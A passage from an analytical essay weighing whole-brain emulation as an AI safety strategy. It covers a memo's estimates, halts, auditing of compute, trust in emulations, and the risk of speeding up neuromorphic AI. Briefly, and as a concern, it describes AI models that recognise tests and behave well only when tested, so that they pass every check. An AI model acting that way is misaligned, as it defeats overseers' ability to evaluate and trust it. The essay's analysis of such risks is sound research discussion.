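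A halt like Pachocki's would end when monitoring improved, whether or not emulations were ready. The memo's formula counts every end to a halt as a collapse, but an end due to better monitoring would be good news and would make emulations less necessary. Counting such endings separately would lower the estimated value of emulation research.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that any agreement would also face competition between companies and countries, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. It says the world doesn't yet have the technical and political tools to do so. Because so many insiders signed, the memo's 1% seems somewhat pessimistic as an estimate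 for some kind of slowdown, but less so for a full halt of a year or more in which emulations also turn out to be useful.

The capability gap would keep growing under a partial slowdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which companies cut the share of their computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. If progress slowed in proportion, AI's efficiency would double every 26 months instead of every 8, so efficiency would still rise by about 37% in the year it took to build an emulation.

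Cheating would matter more as the capability gap grew. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit errors in companies' reports to about 6%. Suppose a company with a million H100s hid 6% of them. If engineered AI had a 1,000-fold advantage, it could do as much work on those 60,000 chips as emulations could on 60 million, more than the whole stock forecast for the end of 2026.

### Is an emulated person more trustworthy than a tested AI?

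Supporters of emulation point out that we know much more about people than about any new kind of mind. A trusted researcher may have a decades-long record of behaviour and colleagues who have seen them under pressure. If the emulation is faithful, all of this is evidence about how it will behave. An AI's developers have to specify or teach the values they want, and may discover too late that the AI learned different ones.

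The memo replies that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than doctors can see inside a person, and have put much more effort into shaping and testing it. Many people are untrustworthy too. Even a good person might change after waking up as software, with thousands of copies and influence over the future of the world. A slight error in the brain model might also produce someone who was effectively drunk or insane.

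Pachocki's own proposal weakens the case for tested AI. He expects the main methods of checking AI to become less reliable as models improve, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test. Emulated people would also know they were being tested, and could lie. But an emulation's builders could compare its answers with what the original person said and did before anyone thought of testing an emulation.

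This evidence is valuable only if the copy is close. The LessWrong critic points out that builders who don't understand part of the brain will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, training the missing part until the whole system works well. A trained part can be useful without being human, so the emulation might behave like the person for 30 seconds but learn in an inhuman way and gradually become someone else. The more of the brain the builders replace with trained parts, the more their emulation needs the same safety testing as an engineered AI.

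Copies of one person would also all share that person's blind spots, whereas one member's blind spot may not matter in a committee of 100 different people. If the copies were enhanced, they could become far more powerful than everyone else. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that societies with such large inequalities have rarely treated their weaker members well. Eth's suggestion of copying people from diverse cultures would help with both problems, but it would require scanning more brains.

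A faithful emulation of a well-known person is probably safer than an engineered AI for a short consultation, because the conditions are close to those in which people knew the original. Neither has a relevant track record for spending decades in charge of powerful AI. A 1,000-fold gap makes this worse for the emulation, because it would be overseeing systems that produce far more work than it could ever read.

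### Would emulation research speed up brain-inspired AI?

Emulation research could make AI more dangerous before it produced any emulations. Eth distinguishes emulation from neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. He agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the least safe kind of AI, because it would be as messy as a brain but lack human compassion. In his J-shaped graph, expected safety falls as AI becomes more like the human brain, then rises steeply as it comes close to being an actual person.

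Researchers would probably develop neuromorphic AI, the lowest part of the curve, on the way to emulation, since both need neuroscience and fast computers. Bostrom therefore suggests that promoting ordinary engineered AI might be better, even if emulation would be safer in itself. Eth thinks researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the right tools. Neuromorphic AI needs an understanding of the brain's principles, while emulation needs detailed data about the brain. He favours nanoscale probes, devices small enough to record inside living neurons, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them.

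The LessWrong critic is much more pessimistic, arguing that a full emulation would be very helpful but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be harmful. Somebody with a good emulation of a mouse, for example, could enlarge its cortex, train it like an ordinary neural network and ignore the project's original purpose. Large teams would also struggle to keep their work secret for many years. The critic mentions Flourish, a company that has already raised $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

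Some advocates want this kind of transfer. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues that if AI hasn't reached human level by the time its computing clusters cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, building larger ones will stop being worthwhile. Developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. He recommends studying whole brains because their abilities may depend on several algorithms working together. His plan is meant to reach AGI, so it would work against anyone who wants to use emulations to delay AGI or make it safer.

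Steven Byrnes replied to the critic that the risk depends on the type of research. He thinks the dangerous part of the brain is the learning algorithm in the cortex, which tens of thousands of papers already describe. A wiring diagram of a whole brain would add little to that work, because it shows what an animal has learned but not how it learns. But the diagram could help a lot with the brain regions behind innate drives such as compassion and loneliness. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at the current rate. Byrnes hopes that understanding these drives would help people design AI with better motives. The critic finds this slightly convincing but doubts that funders can tell the safe projects from the dangerous ones.

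Another reply is that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without relying on brain research, so leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. The critic answers that this undermines the reason for building emulations. If an emulated human could do something important that the best AI can't, then the project must have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could copy it. It is hard to see how an emulation without such an ability would protect anyone.

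The answer doesn't fully work for the reference plan, in which an emulation is useful because of its values. The dilemma is real for the other plans, and emulations' poor performance on equal hardware doesn't resolve it. Developers who extracted the brain's algorithms could run them without simulating its cells. The research behind emulations could therefore make engineered AI much better even if the emulations themselves were useless as workers.

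The memo estimates the effect from the history of AI. It credits neuroscience with about 3% of future AI progress, and assumes that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

So $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day (the memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days). The critic would object that past neuroscience never came close to emulating a brain, so its small contribution is weak evidence about a project that did. The memo allows for a breakthrough by assuming a 20% chance per decade of an insight that saves AI developers five years. This would raise neuroscience's share of progress from 3% to 10% and the estimate to between two and three days.

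The memo finds that the same $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0003 percentage points, so the harm from AI arriving even a day earlier could outweigh the benefit. The two would cancel out if AI arriving a year earlier raised that risk by about 0.14 percentage points. If losing a year of preparation would raise it by more than that, the memo's own numbers imply that the spending would do more harm than good.
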